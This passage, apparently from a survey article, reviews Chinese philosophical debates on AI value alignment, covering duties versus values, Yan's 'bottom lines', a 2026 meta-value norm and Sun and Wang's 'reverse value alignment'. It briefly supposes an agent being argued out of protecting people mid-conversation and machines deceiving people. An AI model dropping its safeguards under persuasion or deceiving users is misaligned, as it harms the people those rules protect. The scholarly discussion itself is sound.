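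The example of the medicine agent shows why duties are hard to explain in terms of values alone. Suppose the agent has promised the old woman not to tell anyone about her missed tablets, and then calculates that telling her daughter would help her health slightly more than it would harm her privacy. If only values count, the promise matters only to the extent that breaking it has bad effects. Most people would think the promise gives the agent a reason to keep quiet regardless of how the benefits and harms balance out. Li proposes to explain value in terms of rightness and rightness in terms of reasons, and finds that several attempts to align AI with human reasons already exist.

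Yan's "bottom lines" work rather like duties, so this objection affects her less than it would affect someone who wanted a machine to maximise human values. But if she derives the bottom lines from values, Li's difficulty arises again in that derivation. An agent guided by reasons, though, still has to recognise which facts in the flat are reasons, which is the same problem of relevance that Dennett illustrated with his example of a robot and a bomb.

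*An Analysis of Meta-value Norms in Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment*, a reply published in 2026, treats symbiosis and reason alignment as bottom-up approaches that cannot replace top-down design, and fits both into alignment under one higher norm. The standard is whether a way for humans and machines to live together could hold universally. Every specific goal or way of behaving is incomplete and open to revision under this standard, but anyone who wants to revise one must give the fullest possible reasons. The abstracts of this reply and of Li Yaming's article do not mention Yan.

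The synthesis is generous to both critics, but it fits poorly with Yan's remedy. A bottom line is useful because it holds against clever arguments for crossing it. Yan could probably accept the norm if it lets a company revise its rules after a public debate. But if it lets the agent revise them during a conversation, a persuasive user could talk the agent out of protecting anyone. Whether the norm is compatible with her remedy therefore depends largely on who may revise the rules. Yan leaves the same gap when she does not specify who sets the principles.

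In May 2026, Sun and Wang's *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* warned of a "reverse value alignment" in which values flow from machines to people, beginning with deception and ending in a kind of colonisation. This danger resembles the alienation that Yan and Cao wrote about in 2020. But Sun and Wang want to treat people and AI as two subjects in balance, which would be hard to reconcile with Yan's earlier view that people are responsible for robots.

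By then alignment was also a national research priority, and the National Social Science Fund (国家社科基金, 2025) invited bids for major projects on topics that included the value alignment of generative AI. There is no evidence that Yan took part in a bid. She has no confirmed publications, grants, talks or press comments from 2025 or 2026, and her latest recorded post is the one at South China Normal University.
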